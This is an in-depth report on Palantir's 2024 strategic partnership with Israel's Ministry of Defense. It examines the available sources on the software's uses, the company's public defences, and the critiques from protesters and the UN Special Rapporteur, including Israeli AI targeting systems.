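# Palantir's 2024 strategic partnership with Israel's Ministry of Defense

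## What was agreed in January 2024 and what is known of the software's use

Palantir Technologies is a US company that sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence services, police forces and businesses. In January 2024, three months into Israel's war with Hamas in Gaza, it agreed a "strategic partnership" with Israel's Ministry of Defense to supply technology for "war-related missions". Neither side has published the contract. Nearly everything defenders and critics have written about it since is based on a few company statements, some press reports without named sources, and one biography of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp.

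Karp and the investor Peter Thiel founded Palantir in 2003. Its early funding included $2 million from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, according to *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a critical profile by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation. Government customers accounted for $1.22 billion of its $2.23 billion revenue in 2023. Israel's Ministry of Defense has its own research and technology arm, the Directorate of Defense Research and Development (DDR&D, or MAFAT, its Hebrew acronym). Its head, Daniel Gold, became well known for managing the development of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system.

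### The announcement

At the start of January 2024 Palantir posted on X and LinkedIn that its board would hold its first meeting of the year in Tel Aviv, where it had never met before. "Our work in the region has never been more vital," the company wrote (quoted by the US journalist James Bamford in an article excerpted in BHRRC's *Palantir allegedly enables Israel's AI targeting amid Israel's war in Gaza*). In an interview during the visit, on Wednesday 10 January, Karp said that since the start of the war "we have begun supplying different products than we supplied before", but declined to say which (Bloomberg, *Palantir Supplying Israel With New Tools Since Hamas War Started*, 2024). Palantir was therefore already supplying new software to Israeli customers before anyone announced a partnership.

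On Thursday 11 January Karp and Thiel met Israeli defence officials in Tel Aviv, and a photograph shows the two men with Gold. The next day Josh Harris, a Palantir executive vice president who had been at the meeting, told Bloomberg's Marissa Newman that the parties had agreed to "harness Palantir's advanced technology in support of war-related missions". He said the partnership aimed to "significantly aid" the ministry "in addressing the current situation in Israel". *Thiel's Palantir, Israel Agree Strategic Partnership for Battle Tech* (Newman, 2024) reported that the company did not specify which technology it would provide or give any other details. Harris's quoted remarks also omit the price, the length of the agreement and the units that would use the software. The term "war-related" could cover both logistics and command.

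On Palantir's earnings call of 5 February, Ryan Taylor, the company's chief revenue and legal officer, told investors that he was proud of the partnership and otherwise repeated Harris's statement almost word for word (Insider Monkey, *Palantir Technologies Inc. (NYSE:PLTR) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024).

Many later accounts are more specific about the technology, and the extra detail can be traced to Newman's Bloomberg report. Right after noting that Palantir had not named the technology, Newman wrote that the company had launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) the year before, and described it as a system that can analyse enemy targets and propose battle plans. She did not write that Israel was buying it, but on 29 January the Israeli business daily Globes wrote in *What is Palantir doing in Israel?* that Bloomberg had "reported that Israel was set to buy" AIP. BDS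 Movement's *Palantir Company Complicity Profile* (2026) also presents the deployment of AIP as part of the deal, in wording close to Bloomberg's, and inserts "[Gaza]" before "war-related missions" in Harris's sentence. Who Profits, an Israeli research group that campaigns against companies involved in the occupation, likewise describes the agreement as covering battlefield decision-making and targeting. Israel did use AIP, as Palantir soon confirmed, but neither party has said in a published statement that AIP was part of the January 2024 agreement.

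Globes also published the only public figure for the deal's value, writing that Palantir expected revenue "in the tens of millions of dollars". It did not give a source or specify the period covered. If the figure is right, $90 million, the top of that range, would be only about 4 per cent of Palantir's 2023 revenue, but a much larger share of the $301 million in revenue it received from governments outside the United States that year.

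Globes reported that Karp went from a public talk at Tel Aviv University to military headquarters in the city and signed an "upgraded" agreement, which implies there was an earlier one. But CTech's *Palantir supplying Israel with technology to help in war effort*, an Israeli report published the day after Harris spoke, treats the partnership as new.

### What the software does

On the same February call, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave the fullest public account of what Israel was using. He said Palantir had "surged support to Israel" so that the Israeli army and intelligence services could use Gaia, Gotham, Foundry and AIP for "tactical command and control, visual intelligence, forensics, readiness and production". The quotations come from MarketBeat's *Palantir Technologies Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, a machine transcript that identifies speakers only by number,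 but a transcript with named speakers confirms that this was Sankar.

This first-hand statement by a senior company officer is the best available evidence on the products, but Sankar was promoting the company to investors and had a reason to make demand sound strong. He did not say which units used which product, or whether the ministry's agreement covered all four.

Gotham is Palantir's main product for armies, intelligence services and police. It collects records from many sources and links those that concern the same person, place or object. An analyst can then search once instead of searching several databases in turn, and can follow the links, for example from a phone number to its owner and then to the owner's vehicle. AFSC adds that Gotham can connect to sensors and drones and assign them tasks. Gaia shows the linked data on a live map.

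Foundry does similar work for organisations rather than for investigations. Palantir built it mainly for commercial customers, who use it to run supply chains and production. An army would most naturally use it to predict when equipment will fail, track stocks and plan transport, which fits the "readiness and production" on Sankar's list.

AIP sits on top of the others and connects language models to a customer's data and to other programs. AFSC calls it Palantir's large language model, which is slightly inaccurate. Sankar gave investors an example from a construction and engineering firm. When a notice arrives that something has disrupted production, a language model turns it into figures that a scheduling program can use. That program works out how the disruption affects the plan, then runs again to produce possible responses. A system that "proposes battle plans" presumably works in much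 the same way with military data, and its proposals would depend on the data and programs that the army connects to it. How Israeli users set it up is not public.

According to Bloomberg, Palantir told analysts in November 2023 that Israel was also using a fifth product, Government Web Services. Palantir built this infrastructure to install and update its own software on secure government networks, then opened it up so that other defence companies could build on it. It delivers software but does not itself analyse intelligence.

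Along with a software licence, Palantir provides analysts and AI specialists who work beside the customer, adapt the system and help draw conclusions from it. Globes wrote that armies cannot run the software by themselves, and that this is a problem for Israel because its officers have to discuss classified matters with employees of a foreign company and come to depend on them. An army can partly address this by having the software process and store data at its own sites, or by reducing classified material to an unclassified signal, sending that out for analysis and taking back only the findings.

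Israelis disagreed about the arrangement at the time. A senior figure in the defence market, quoted anonymously by Globes, complained that the defence establishment was spending US aid money on something Israeli companies could build, and said it was easier to let an Israeli company deep into the security systems. Liran Antebi of the Institute for National Security Studies, a Tel Aviv think tank, doubted that Israel could supply everything itself given the pace of AI development, and wanted it to study systems that its enemies would soon have.

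### Which Israeli bodies used it

Globes reported that Palantir was "believed to be finding it difficult to gain entry" to the defence establishment and was far less central in Israel than in Ukraine. It said the company helped the army with aspects of logistics and manpower management but did not work with military intelligence. It also said that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had both examined the system and decided against it. Globes cited no sources for these claims, named or anonymous.

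Michael Steinberger, a contributor to *The New York Times Magazine*, describes a much larger role for the software in *The Philosopher in the Valley*, his 2025 biography of Karp. He writes that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, already used it before the war, and that Shin Bet and the army wanted it after 7 October 2023. Demand was so great that Palantir sent engineers from London to get Israeli users online. Inside Telecom's *Palantir's AI Platforms Were Used in Lebanon's Pager, Walkie Talkie Bombings* reports that the company also rented extra office space in Tel Aviv to train intelligence analysts.

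Steinberger also writes that the army used the software in several raids in Gaza that freed hostages, and in the 2024 campaign in Lebanon that "decimated Hezbollah's top leadership". He says it was "also used in Operation Grim Beeper", the September 2024 attack in which Israel detonated booby-trapped pagers and walkie-talkies belonging to members of Hezbollah. The attack killed 42 people and wounded thousands, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel/Lebanon* (2025). That article mistakenly calls the book Karp's own, which would make the passage an admission by Palantir's chief executive. The Libertarian Institute correctly attributes the claim to Steinberger, a journalist. It is unclear from the sentences quoted in the press whether the software tracked people, sorted intercepts or kept a schedule.

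Bamford, who has written for decades about US intelligence agencies, makes the most serious claim. He told the broadcaster *Democracy Now!* that Palantir had given Unit 8200 "an enormous amount of assistance" with targeting. The BDS Movement repeats this and dates the help to "at least 2013", but its quotation from him does not include that date.

| Israeli body | Accounts of use or demand | Accounts against |
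|---|---|---|
| Army, apart from intelligence | Globes: logistics and manpower. Sankar: command and control, imagery, forensics, readiness, production (for army and intelligence services together). Steinberger: hostage raids, Lebanon | None |
| Military intelligence, including Unit 8200 | Bamford: help with targeting | Globes: Unit 8200 examined it and declined. AFSC: a 2014 trial of Gotham, after which military intelligence chose an internal system |
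| Shin Bet | Steinberger: wanted it after 7 October 2023 | Globes: examined it and declined |
| Mossad | Steinberger: a user before the war. AFSC: Gotham for "nearly a decade" before October 2023 | None |

Some of these accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Steinberger writes that Shin Bet asked for the software, while Globes reports that the agency looked at it and turned it down. These can both be true, and Shin Bet could also have changed its mind after January 2024. The "intelligence services" Sankar mentioned need not include Unit 8200 or Shin Bet, since the term could refer to Mossad. The operations in Lebanon took place months after the Globes article, so they do not contradict it.

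Two conflicts between the sources are harder to resolve. Globes reported that the army used the software only for logistics and manpower, but one week later Sankar listed command and control and visual intelligence. The newspaper's information may already have been out of date, or Sankar may have been counting uses that had barely begun. His statement deserves more weight on the range of uses because he was in a position to know and put his name to it. The other conflict concerns Unit 8200. Bamford and Globes cannot both be right about the same period, and neither offers a document or a named witness. The failed trial of 2014 gives some support to Globes's account, but AFSC takes it from a single source, so the question remains open.

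### When work for the ministry began

In April 2025, Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territory, wrote to Palantir alleging that it had supplied the ministry since 2015. Palantir replied in its *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025) that its work with the ministry "only began in the wake of the attacks of 7 October 2023", and that its earlier Israeli customers were all civilian agencies. It also wrote that its work in Israel "long predates" the attacks.

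Those two statements are consistent if the earlier work was for someone other than the ministry. Mizroch writes in *The Controversial Company Betting Big on Israel* that Sankar led that work from the start of the company's activities in Israel in 2013. Karp's remark on the February 2024 call that "within weeks" of the attack "we were on the ground" also fits the company's chronology. The "upgraded" agreement in Globes fits too if the ministry signed a first contract in the last weeks of 2023 and replaced it in January, but that is a guess, and no one has reported such a contract.

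Mossad answers to the prime minister, not the Ministry of Defense, so a decade of Mossad use would be consistent with Palantir's first claim. It would be consistent with the second only if "civilian agencies" includes a foreign intelligence service. That reading is defensible in the narrow sense that Mossad is not part of the army, but few readers of the letter would have taken it that way. The reported trial by military intelligence in 2014 is a more direct problem, because military intelligence is not civilian on any reading. Either the trial did not happen as AFSC's source describes it, or Palantir did not count a trial as "provision of software". The head of Palantir's Israeli operations, whom AFSC also quotes, has said that the company is there "to work with the Israeli security system" and that this "was and remains" its focus, which fits poorly with the idea that its customers before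 October 2023 were civilian in the everyday sense.

In an April 2025 statement, Palantir (2025) denied any part in Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. It said it was proud to support Israeli defence missions "in other programs and contexts", but did not name them.

### Kiryat Gat and later contracts

Since October 2025, Palantir's software has also been used at the Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel. The US military set up the centre to carry out the Trump administration's plan for Gaza. AFSC lists Palantir's role there separately from its work for the Israeli army. Intelligence Online's *Barbaricum, les petites mains de Palantir pour épauler le renseignement sur Gaza* (2026) describes a joint US-Israeli military intelligence centre that runs on Palantir's platform. The software's operators there work for Barbaricum, a contractor to the US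 intelligence community, and are not serving soldiers or Palantir staff.

This is US work in Israel, and it does not show what the ministry bought in January 2024. Nor does the use of Maven, the US military's AI system, which runs on Palantir software and which AFSC says helped defend Israel against Iranian missiles in October 2024 and June 2025. Israeli officers at Kiryat Gat may well see what the platform produces, but they would do so through their partnership with the US military, not through the ministry's agreement with Palantir.

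It is unclear whether the agreement is still running, because the parties never disclosed its length. Neither the BDS Movement's profile, dated February 2026, nor AFSC's, which gives contract totals up to June 2026, mentions a renewal, an extension or a second contract with the ministry, though both groups had every reason to report one. This is weak evidence that the agreement has ended, since the ministry could extend it without an announcement. The ministry has meanwhile bought comparable software from an Israeli supplier. In August 2026, a subsidiary of Jeen Technologies won a ministry order worth 14.9 million shekels, its largest so far, for an AI platform to support intelligence, operations and decision-making, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract*.

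## How Alex Karp and Palantir defend the work

Karp makes most of the public case for Palantir's work in Israel, in interviews, speeches and a book he co-wrote. Other executives say little, though in April 2025 the company sent a long letter on the subject to a human rights organisation. Between them, Karp and the company make four independent arguments: that companies should openly choose sides and arm democracies, that Israel may defend itself after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, that good software spares civilians by helping soldiers make better decisions, and that people make the decisions, whatever the software proposes.

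### Choosing a side

Well before the war, Karp wanted Palantir to take sides. At a World Economic Forum event in January 2023, he said the company was looking for people who wanted to be "on the side of the West". He told anyone who disagreed, "Bless you. Don't work here" (Fortune (2023)).

Karp argues that a technology company cannot stay out of politics by refusing military work, because less scrupulous states will build the same tools. Google declined to renew its contract for the US military's Project Maven in 2018 after its staff protested, and Palantir took on the work. Karp asked whether people wanted the world order shaped by those without "a significant commitment to human rights", according to The Washington Free Beacon's *Karp's Quest to Save the Shire*, a sympathetic review of Steinberger's biography. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic*,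 the book Karp wrote with his head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. They argue that US technology companies have a "moral debt" to the United States, whose government helped to build their industry, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*. They also want American firms to build AI weapons because, they say, adversaries will not stop to debate whether to do the same.

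On this view, Israel needs no special justification as a customer. In a 2025 letter, Palantir described its work there as "in line with our global support of US allies and liberal democracies". This is a good answer to people who think a software company can avoid wrongdoing by refusing all military work, but a much weaker one to people who object to a particular customer's conduct in a particular war. A democracy can fight unlawfully, and its status as an ally doesn't determine when a supplier should stop working with it.

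Karp applied the principle to Israel within days of the attack. On 15 October 2023 Palantir took out a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* that read "Palantir Stands with Israel" (Jewish Business News (2024)). On 2 December, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, he said that as far as he could tell, the only companies that had been publicly pro-Israel were Booz Allen, Anduril and Palantir. At the same event he gave the Democrats, whom he then supported, "a sort of ultimatum" to denounce the campus protests against the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

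In January 2024, during the visit that produced the partnership, Karp spoke at Tel Aviv University with the Israeli entrepreneur Yossi Vardi. Karp said that few companies speak out because they think they can "skirt by with no opinion", but that everyone has an opinion on Israel (CTech). On the February earnings call, he told investors he was "exceedingly proud" that Palantir was involved in "operationally crucial operations in Israel".

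### The staff who left

Karp acknowledged that some employees had left over his support for Israel. "We've lost employees, I'm sure we'll lose employees," he told CNBC's *Money Movers* in March 2024 (Pringle, 2024, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp knows staff will keep quitting over his pro-Israel views*). He said that if you never lose an employee over a position, it isn't a position. He also said that backing Israel "definitively was not an economic decision", because Israel was not a commercially relevant part of the business and speaking up was controversial in much larger markets. He saw the issue as part of a broader question, "Do you believe in the West?"

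The known figures roughly support what Karp says about the money, since even the highest reading of the Globes estimate would make the Israeli deal a small part of Palantir's revenue. But a public stance can bring in business elsewhere, and Karp knows it. "Being unpopular pays the bills," he told Steinberger, according to Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025). So the sacrifice he offers as proof of sincerity may be smaller than it looks. That doesn't show he is insincere, because people can profit from things they believe.

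The number of employees who left Palantir over Israel is unknown. The company had around 4,000 employees in 2022, and Karp gave CNBC no figure for departures. Steinberger has spoken of internal dissent. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *Is Alex Karp for real?* that Karp's opinions had caused some employees to leave, but did not distinguish his views on Israel from his other views. The best-known staff protest, an open letter signed by 13 former employees in 2025, criticised Palantir's work with the Trump administration, so it is not evidence that staff left over Israel.

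Karp has not softened his defense of the work. In August 2024 he told *The New York Times*, "I'm not apologizing for giving our product to Ukraine or Israel" (Fortune (2024)). Steinberger writes that Karp was privately furious, mostly with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, about the security lapses before 7 October. That anger is not evidence that he objected to how Israel fought after the attack.

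### "Mostly terrorists, that's true"

Karp made his most quoted remark on the subject on 30 April 2025 at the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of lawmakers and technology executives in Washington. He was on stage discussing his book when a woman in the audience shouted that he was "getting wealthy off of killing Palestinians" and that Palantir's technology was killing her family. Israel Hayom's *Palantir's Alex Karp shuts down pro-Palestinian heckler in resurfaced clip* (2025) has the fullest account, though the newspaper is plainly on Karp's side.

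Karp began to answer, "I think the primary cause of death to Palestinians..." A woman interrupted him, saying, "Your AI and your technology from Palantir kills Palestinians." Karp replied, "Mostly terrorists. That's true."

As she went on shouting, Karp asked why she would not let him talk if her argument was so strong. He then resumed his unfinished sentence, saying the primary cause of Palestinian deaths was that Hamas had realised there were "millions and millions of useful idiots". She interrupted again before he could finish. Jacob Helberg, the forum's co-founder, stepped in to support him and called security, and the crowd applauded Karp.

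After security removed the protester, Karp said that the obvious solution to war was for the West to have the strongest and most precise weapons possible, and that the best way to minimise deaths was to be "so strong that nobody attacks you". He said the protester thought he was evil, and he called her "an unwitting product of an evil force, Hamas". Combs (2025), in *Palantir's Alex Karp tells pro-Palestine protester she is 'product of an evil force'*, reports that Karp briefly acknowledged the scale of death among Palestinians before defending the company. Combs says the exchange lasted about ten minutes, but the timestamps that The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast lists for the forum's own recording allow for less than six and a half, including Karp's remarks afterwards.

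On the plain reading, Karp conceded that Palantir's technology contributes to the killing of Palestinians and, since he said "mostly", that some of the dead are not terrorists. AFSC describes the remark as a public admission that the company "is involved in killing Palestinians", which is a fair paraphrase. The sentence Karp called true was about Palantir's technology, though he was answering a heckler on the spot and may have meant only that most of the people Israel kills are terrorists. Israel Hayom defended the company by saying that it has no AI model and "just analyzes data" from its clients, a defense Karp could have given but did not.

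Karp named no product, operation, military unit or date. He did not say that the software chose anyone as a target, and contributing to a killing could mean anything from mapping a building to planning the supply of ammunition. He gave no figures to support "mostly", and a software supplier would not necessarily have any. The remark is therefore decent evidence that Karp believes Palantir's software plays a part in lethal operations, but hardly any evidence of what that part is. It is also consistent with the company's denial, nine days earlier, of any role in the Lavender and Gospel targeting systems.

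Karp's unfinished sentence belongs to the argument from self-defence. He presumably meant that Hamas began the war by killing some 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages, that it expects Palestinian deaths to turn foreign opinion against Israel, and that protesters who blame Israel or its suppliers reward that strategy. Steinberger told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Karp, once a protester himself, thinks the campus protests are "riddled with antisemitism". Even if Hamas bears heavy blame for these deaths, a right to fight back does not settle what Israel owes civilians or how its army may fight, because the laws of war bind both sides regardless of who started the war.

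### Precision and civilian deaths

Karp argues that armies should fight with precision. If an army knows more exactly who is in a building, it can hit the fighter and spare the family next door, or call off the strike. This argument should appeal most to people who dislike the war because, if it is right, refusing to sell the software would leave Israel fighting with worse information and killing more bystanders. Karp also cites deterrence, although Hamas attacked on 7 October when Israel was far stronger.

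The same software also makes targeting faster, which could offset any lives saved through precision. In March 2026 Karp said that the United States could now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026)). If software halves the number of civilians who die in each strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. Whether precision saves lives overall depends on what commanders do with the time they gain, and Palantir's letter contains no figures on this for Israel or anywhere else.

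Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, analysed early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced it, with no evidence that it had reduced harm. In the version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi also found no evidence that targeting had become more accurate. Harm can rise for reasons other than software, such as looser rules on when to strike, and early Maven in Somalia differs greatly from Palantir's current products in Gaza. Still, Karp treats the benefit as obvious, and Shabibi found no evidence of it in the nearest outside test.

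Palantir has recently emphasized this argument more. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), published on 18 November, the same day as Shabibi's investigation, reported the company's focus on civilian protection and linked it to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. A week earlier, Karp had told Politico that "all of our products are essentially progressive" and that the Democrats had corrected themselves enough to win back his support in 2028 (Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026)). The timing, just after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, suggests a commercial motive for the emphasis, though that doesn't affect whether the claim about civilians is correct.

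### Who decides, and what safeguards apply

Palantir's fullest statement on human rights is a letter to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC) dated 21 April 2025 and signed by Courtney Bowman, its global director of privacy and civil liberties. The BHRRC had asked the company to respond to critical articles in The Cradle and The Nation. Palantir (2025) complains that neither publication asked it for comment, and objects that both treated genocide as a settled fact when no court had ruled on it. It also states that its software "is built to ensure that the relevant subject matter experts" make the most consequential decisions, especially those that affect lives.

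That last claim comes in a passage about the US military, and Palantir does not explain how the design would hold an Israeli officer to it. Saying that people "ultimately" decide also leaves open how carefully they do so, since an officer who spends an hour on a proposed target and one who approves it in twenty seconds have both made the decision. If people do weigh each case, most of the responsibility for a bad strike lies with the army. But if Palantir takes pride in "operationally crucial" work, it can hardly treat its contribution as incidental when an operation goes wrong.

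The letter lists four safeguards and says that any continuation or expansion of the work in Israel is subject to the company's human rights checks, but outsiders can verify little of this.

| Claimed safeguard | What an outsider can see | What only Palantir or its customer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Screening customers for risk before work begins | A published human rights policy that, according to Palantir, includes "redlines" | Whether Palantir screened the ministry, when, and with what result |
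| Reviewing new uses of its products | Nothing specific to Israel | Which uses came up, and whether Palantir refused or changed any |
| Building privacy protection into the products | General descriptions on the company's blog | Which features Israeli users switched on |
| Responding to concerns about how third parties use the products | Its replies to BHRRC and to the UN Special Rapporteur | Whether a complaint has ever altered the work |

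Palantir may have had little time to screen Israel's Ministry of Defense as a customer. Its work in Israel predates the war, as the letter says, but it told the UN Special Rapporteur that its work for the ministry started only after the attacks of 7 October. Karp says Palantir was involved in operations in Israel within weeks. If those operations were for the ministry, and Palantir had not assessed it earlier, the company did the screening in a few weeks at most, during a war in which it had already publicly taken Israel's side. It may still have screened the ministry properly, but those conditions would have made it harder to turn the customer down.

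Palantir could more plausibly review new uses than most software firms could, because its specialists work beside the customer and can see what the system is doing. Their access would also make it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know about those uses.

Privacy features mainly control who may see which data, so they address surveillance better than they address bombing. The most relevant one is probably the audit trail, which records what each user did in the system. Karp believes that democracies eventually hold officials to account, and Albergotti describes the audit trail as that belief built into the product, because a future administration could use it to examine what US immigration officers are doing today. An Israeli inquiry could presumably examine the army's records in the same way, but families in Gaza, shareholders and journalists could do so only if Israel chose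 to release them.

### The Israeli argument over military value

The public argument in Israel has been more about whether the army needs Palantir than about ethics. Liran Antebi, who made a case for the software to Globes in January 2024, said Israel was losing ground in a global AI arms race because it had no AI strategy. She therefore wanted the country to study foreign systems, and Ukraine is the obvious example of what it could learn. Palantir's MetaConstellation gives Ukrainian forces images from a huge network of satellites, so they can find, track and strike a target in one fast cycle.

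The unnamed industry figure who told Globes that Israeli companies could build the same thing may well have had a product to sell, but the objection has since gained support. In November 2025 Alex Moore, a Palantir veteran who now invests in defence start-ups, argued that Israel's mix of urgency, talent and battlefield data was producing innovation at a pace unfamiliar in the United States (CTech's *Palantir*). The ministry's 2026 order from Jeen's defence subsidiary shows that it will buy this kind of platform locally. Antebi's argument still holds, since an army can study a foreign system for a few years and then build its own. Her plan works less well if Palantir's own analysts do much of the skilled work, because they then gain the experience instead of the army.

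Depending on a supplier is also riskier when it chooses its customers based on its convictions. Karp's loyalty to Israel is not in doubt, but a later chief executive could choose differently, and by then Israel would have built part of its war planning on Palantir's software.

Shay Michel, who runs the Tel Aviv office of the investment firm Merlin Ventures, doubted that Israel needed better software. "Even without Palantir, we have excellent systems today," he told Globes. He blamed the 7 October attack on arrogance and a lack of seriousness among the people in charge. Globes judged that Palantir's software would probably not have prevented the attack, since it can only work with the information it receives.

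## The case against the work made by protesters and the UN Special Rapporteur

Protesters have demanded since early in the war that Palantir stop working for the Israeli military, and in 2025 the UN Special Rapporteur Francesca Albanese made a legal argument for this demand. The UN Human Rights Council appoints Special Rapporteurs as independent experts, and their reports do not bind states or companies.

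### The protests

In *How US Intelligence and an American Company Feed Israel's Killing Machine*, Bamford (2024) reported in April that dozens of pro-Palestinian protesters and health workers had gathered at Palantir's UK headquarters in Soho Square, London, and accused the company of being "complicit" in war crimes. Bamford also quoted Karp as asking, "If I were younger at college, would I be protesting me?"

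In November 2023 Palantir won a £330 million contract to join up patient data for Britain's National Health Service. Health workers have also campaigned against this contract on human rights, privacy and quality grounds, according to AFSC. In June 2025 the British Medical Association, a doctors' union with nearly 200,000 members, passed a resolution calling the NHS partnership "unacceptable", partly because of Palantir's record of "creating discriminatory policing software".

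In the United States, students pressed universities to sell their shares. San Francisco State University sold its holdings in Palantir and three other companies in August 2024, and the University of San Francisco announced a similar plan in May 2025 in response to student demands. The University of San Francisco's four holdings totaled about $2.8 million, so the move was mainly symbolic. Other protesters confronted Karp in person, including at the Hill and Valley Forum in April 2025.

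It is hard to say how much of this pressure is about Israel. Campaigners were already targeting Palantir in 2019 over its work for US immigration authorities, and several of the politicians who gave away Palantir-linked donations in 2026 sent the money to immigrant rights groups. London's mayor blocked a £50 million police contract with Palantir in May 2026, when activists had been calling for the city to cut ties with the company, but the stated reason was a breach of procurement rules. AFSC's list of what campaigns against Palantir have achieved included no change to the company's work in Israel as of June 2026.

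### Albanese's paragraph on Palantir

Albanese wrote to Palantir on 22 April 2025 and the company replied on 22 May. Her report to the Human Rights Council, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (Albanese 2025), is dated 2 July and covers arms makers, banks, universities and technology firms. It draws on more than 200 submissions and a database of about 1,000 corporate entities. She notified over 45 of the entities she named, and 18 replied.

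Albanese's discussion of Palantir takes up most of one paragraph, number 42. She writes that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" the company has provided predictive policing technology, infrastructure for building and deploying military software, and AIP. UN investigators commonly use that standard of proof, which is well below the one required for a criminal conviction. She cites six links for all three claims in a single footnote, without specifying which link supports which claim. The table matches the links to the claims by subject.

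| Claim | Closest source in the footnote | What the source shows | Palantir's reply of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing technology | A 2017 Haaretz investigation | A competitor named Palantir as a supplier of predictive systems to Israeli security bodies | Denies it, for Israel and everywhere else |
| Infrastructure for military software | Palantir's announcement of Government Web Services | The product exists | Does not mention it |
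| AIP | Palantir's product page and two magazine articles | The product exists. Bamford says Israel bought it but gives no source. Responsible Statecraft is unsure of Palantir's role | Quotes the allegation, then denies a part in Lavender and Gospel |

The sixth link leads to a Palantir filing with the US securities regulator, with no page number to show what Albanese took from it.

### Predictive policing

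Haaretz described a real and troubling system. After a wave of stabbings and car-rammings began in September 2015, Israeli intelligence officers studied the early attackers and built three or four general profiles from details such as age, home, family and social media posts. A computer system flagged Palestinians who fitted a profile, and officers met almost daily to decide what to do about them. In little over a year the method identified some 2,200 people, and the army and Shin Bet arrested about 400 of them. Haaretz also interviewed Palestinians whom Israel had detained over Facebook posts. One widow spent eight months in detention without trial over a picture of her husband, killed in a road accident, which she had posted with the words "May God unite us in heaven". AURDIP reposted the investigation as *The Facebook arrests*, which appears to be the same article that Albanese cites under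 another headline.

The link to Palantir comes from one man, Guy Caspi, who ran Fifth Dimension, an Israeli company that developed predictive software for security agencies. He told Haaretz that only his company and Palantir provided Israeli security organisations with predictive systems for intelligence work. Palantir did not comment. Caspi was well placed to know the market, but he also had a commercial reason to present his firm as the only rival to an industry leader.

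He did not say that Palantir's software flagged the people Israel arrested. Haaretz and Journalismfund Europe, which supported the investigation, both wrote that the Israeli authorities had developed the alert system. The New Arab's *Precrime* (2017) attributes the program to several Israeli companies. Palantir is an American company, so it fits neither description. The Haaretz article is therefore some evidence that Palantir sold Israel some kind of predictive software, but very little evidence that the company had a part in these arrests.

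The BDS Movement later stated as fact that Palantir provided "predictive systems" in September 2015 and that Palestinians went to prison as a result. The date appears to be a misreading of the Haaretz article, which gives it as the start of the attacks, not the date of a sale. AFSC is more careful, writing that a source "linked" Palantir to the tools. The Norwegian investor Storebrand also relied on the claim.

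Palantir replied to Albanese that it has never supported predictive policing in Israel or any other country. The claim about other countries is the easiest to challenge. AFSC says Palantir has supplied US police with software that flags people whose routines and associations resemble those of gang members, even when nothing suggests they have committed a crime. Most people would call that predictive policing. If Palantir defines the term narrowly enough to exclude this software, its denial about Israel is also narrower than it seems.

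The company also wrote that it does not sell software to enable "unlawful surveillance" and that customers use it on data to which they have "lawful access". That is less reassuring in the West Bank than it would be elsewhere, because surveillance can be lawful under military rule and still violate people's rights. Itamar Mann, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, told Haaretz that Israel's military courts in the West Bank do not protect freedom of speech as courts inside Israel do.

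Albanese changed her allegation after Palantir replied. In her April letter, as Palantir quotes it, she wrote that the company had supplied the Israeli government, including the Ministry of Defense, since 2015. She dropped the date and the ministry from the published report, but she did not mention that Palantir had denied the claim, even though she cited the company's letter on a different point in the sentence before the claim. This is a serious omission because the claim is the weakest of her three and the only one that Palantir rejected outright.

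### The software infrastructure and AIP

Albanese's second claim is probably right, but her footnote does not show it. Palantir launched Government Web Services in September 2023, before the war, so the launch announcement can hardly document wartime supply to Israel. Sankar's prepared remarks about the service in Palantir's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) do not mention Israel. The company's reported remark to analysts that Israel was using the service, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, is better evidence. Palantir's letter to Albanese neither confirms nor denies that Israel was using it.

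The claim about AIP is also stronger than its sources. Bamford writes that the January 2024 agreement involved selling the ministry an AI platform that makes "life-or-death determinations" about targets, but he cites no document or witness. He also blames Palantir's technology for the strike in early April 2024 that killed seven people in three marked vehicles of the aid group World Central Kitchen, again without evidence. In its April 2025 letter to the Resource Centre, Palantir quoted that passage among allegations it called "blatantly unsubstantiated and incorrect".

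The other magazine article weakens the paragraph it is meant to support. Responsible Statecraft left the question open ("so who knows"), concluding that it was "not clear that Palantir's fingerprints" were on the army's targeting programs.

Albanese's footnote does not cite a much better source that was available to her, Sankar's February 2024 statement to investors. That statement establishes that Israel had AIP. It does not support her description of AIP as a tool for "automated decision-making", which is a claim about how soldiers used it.

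### Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Much of the public anger concerns three Israeli systems that Albanese names at the start of paragraph 42. Gospel identifies buildings as possible targets, and Lavender identifies people. Intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that Lavender scored every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was male, although officers knew that around 10 per cent of the names were wrong. The third system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man was at home, so that the air force could bomb him there, often with his family.

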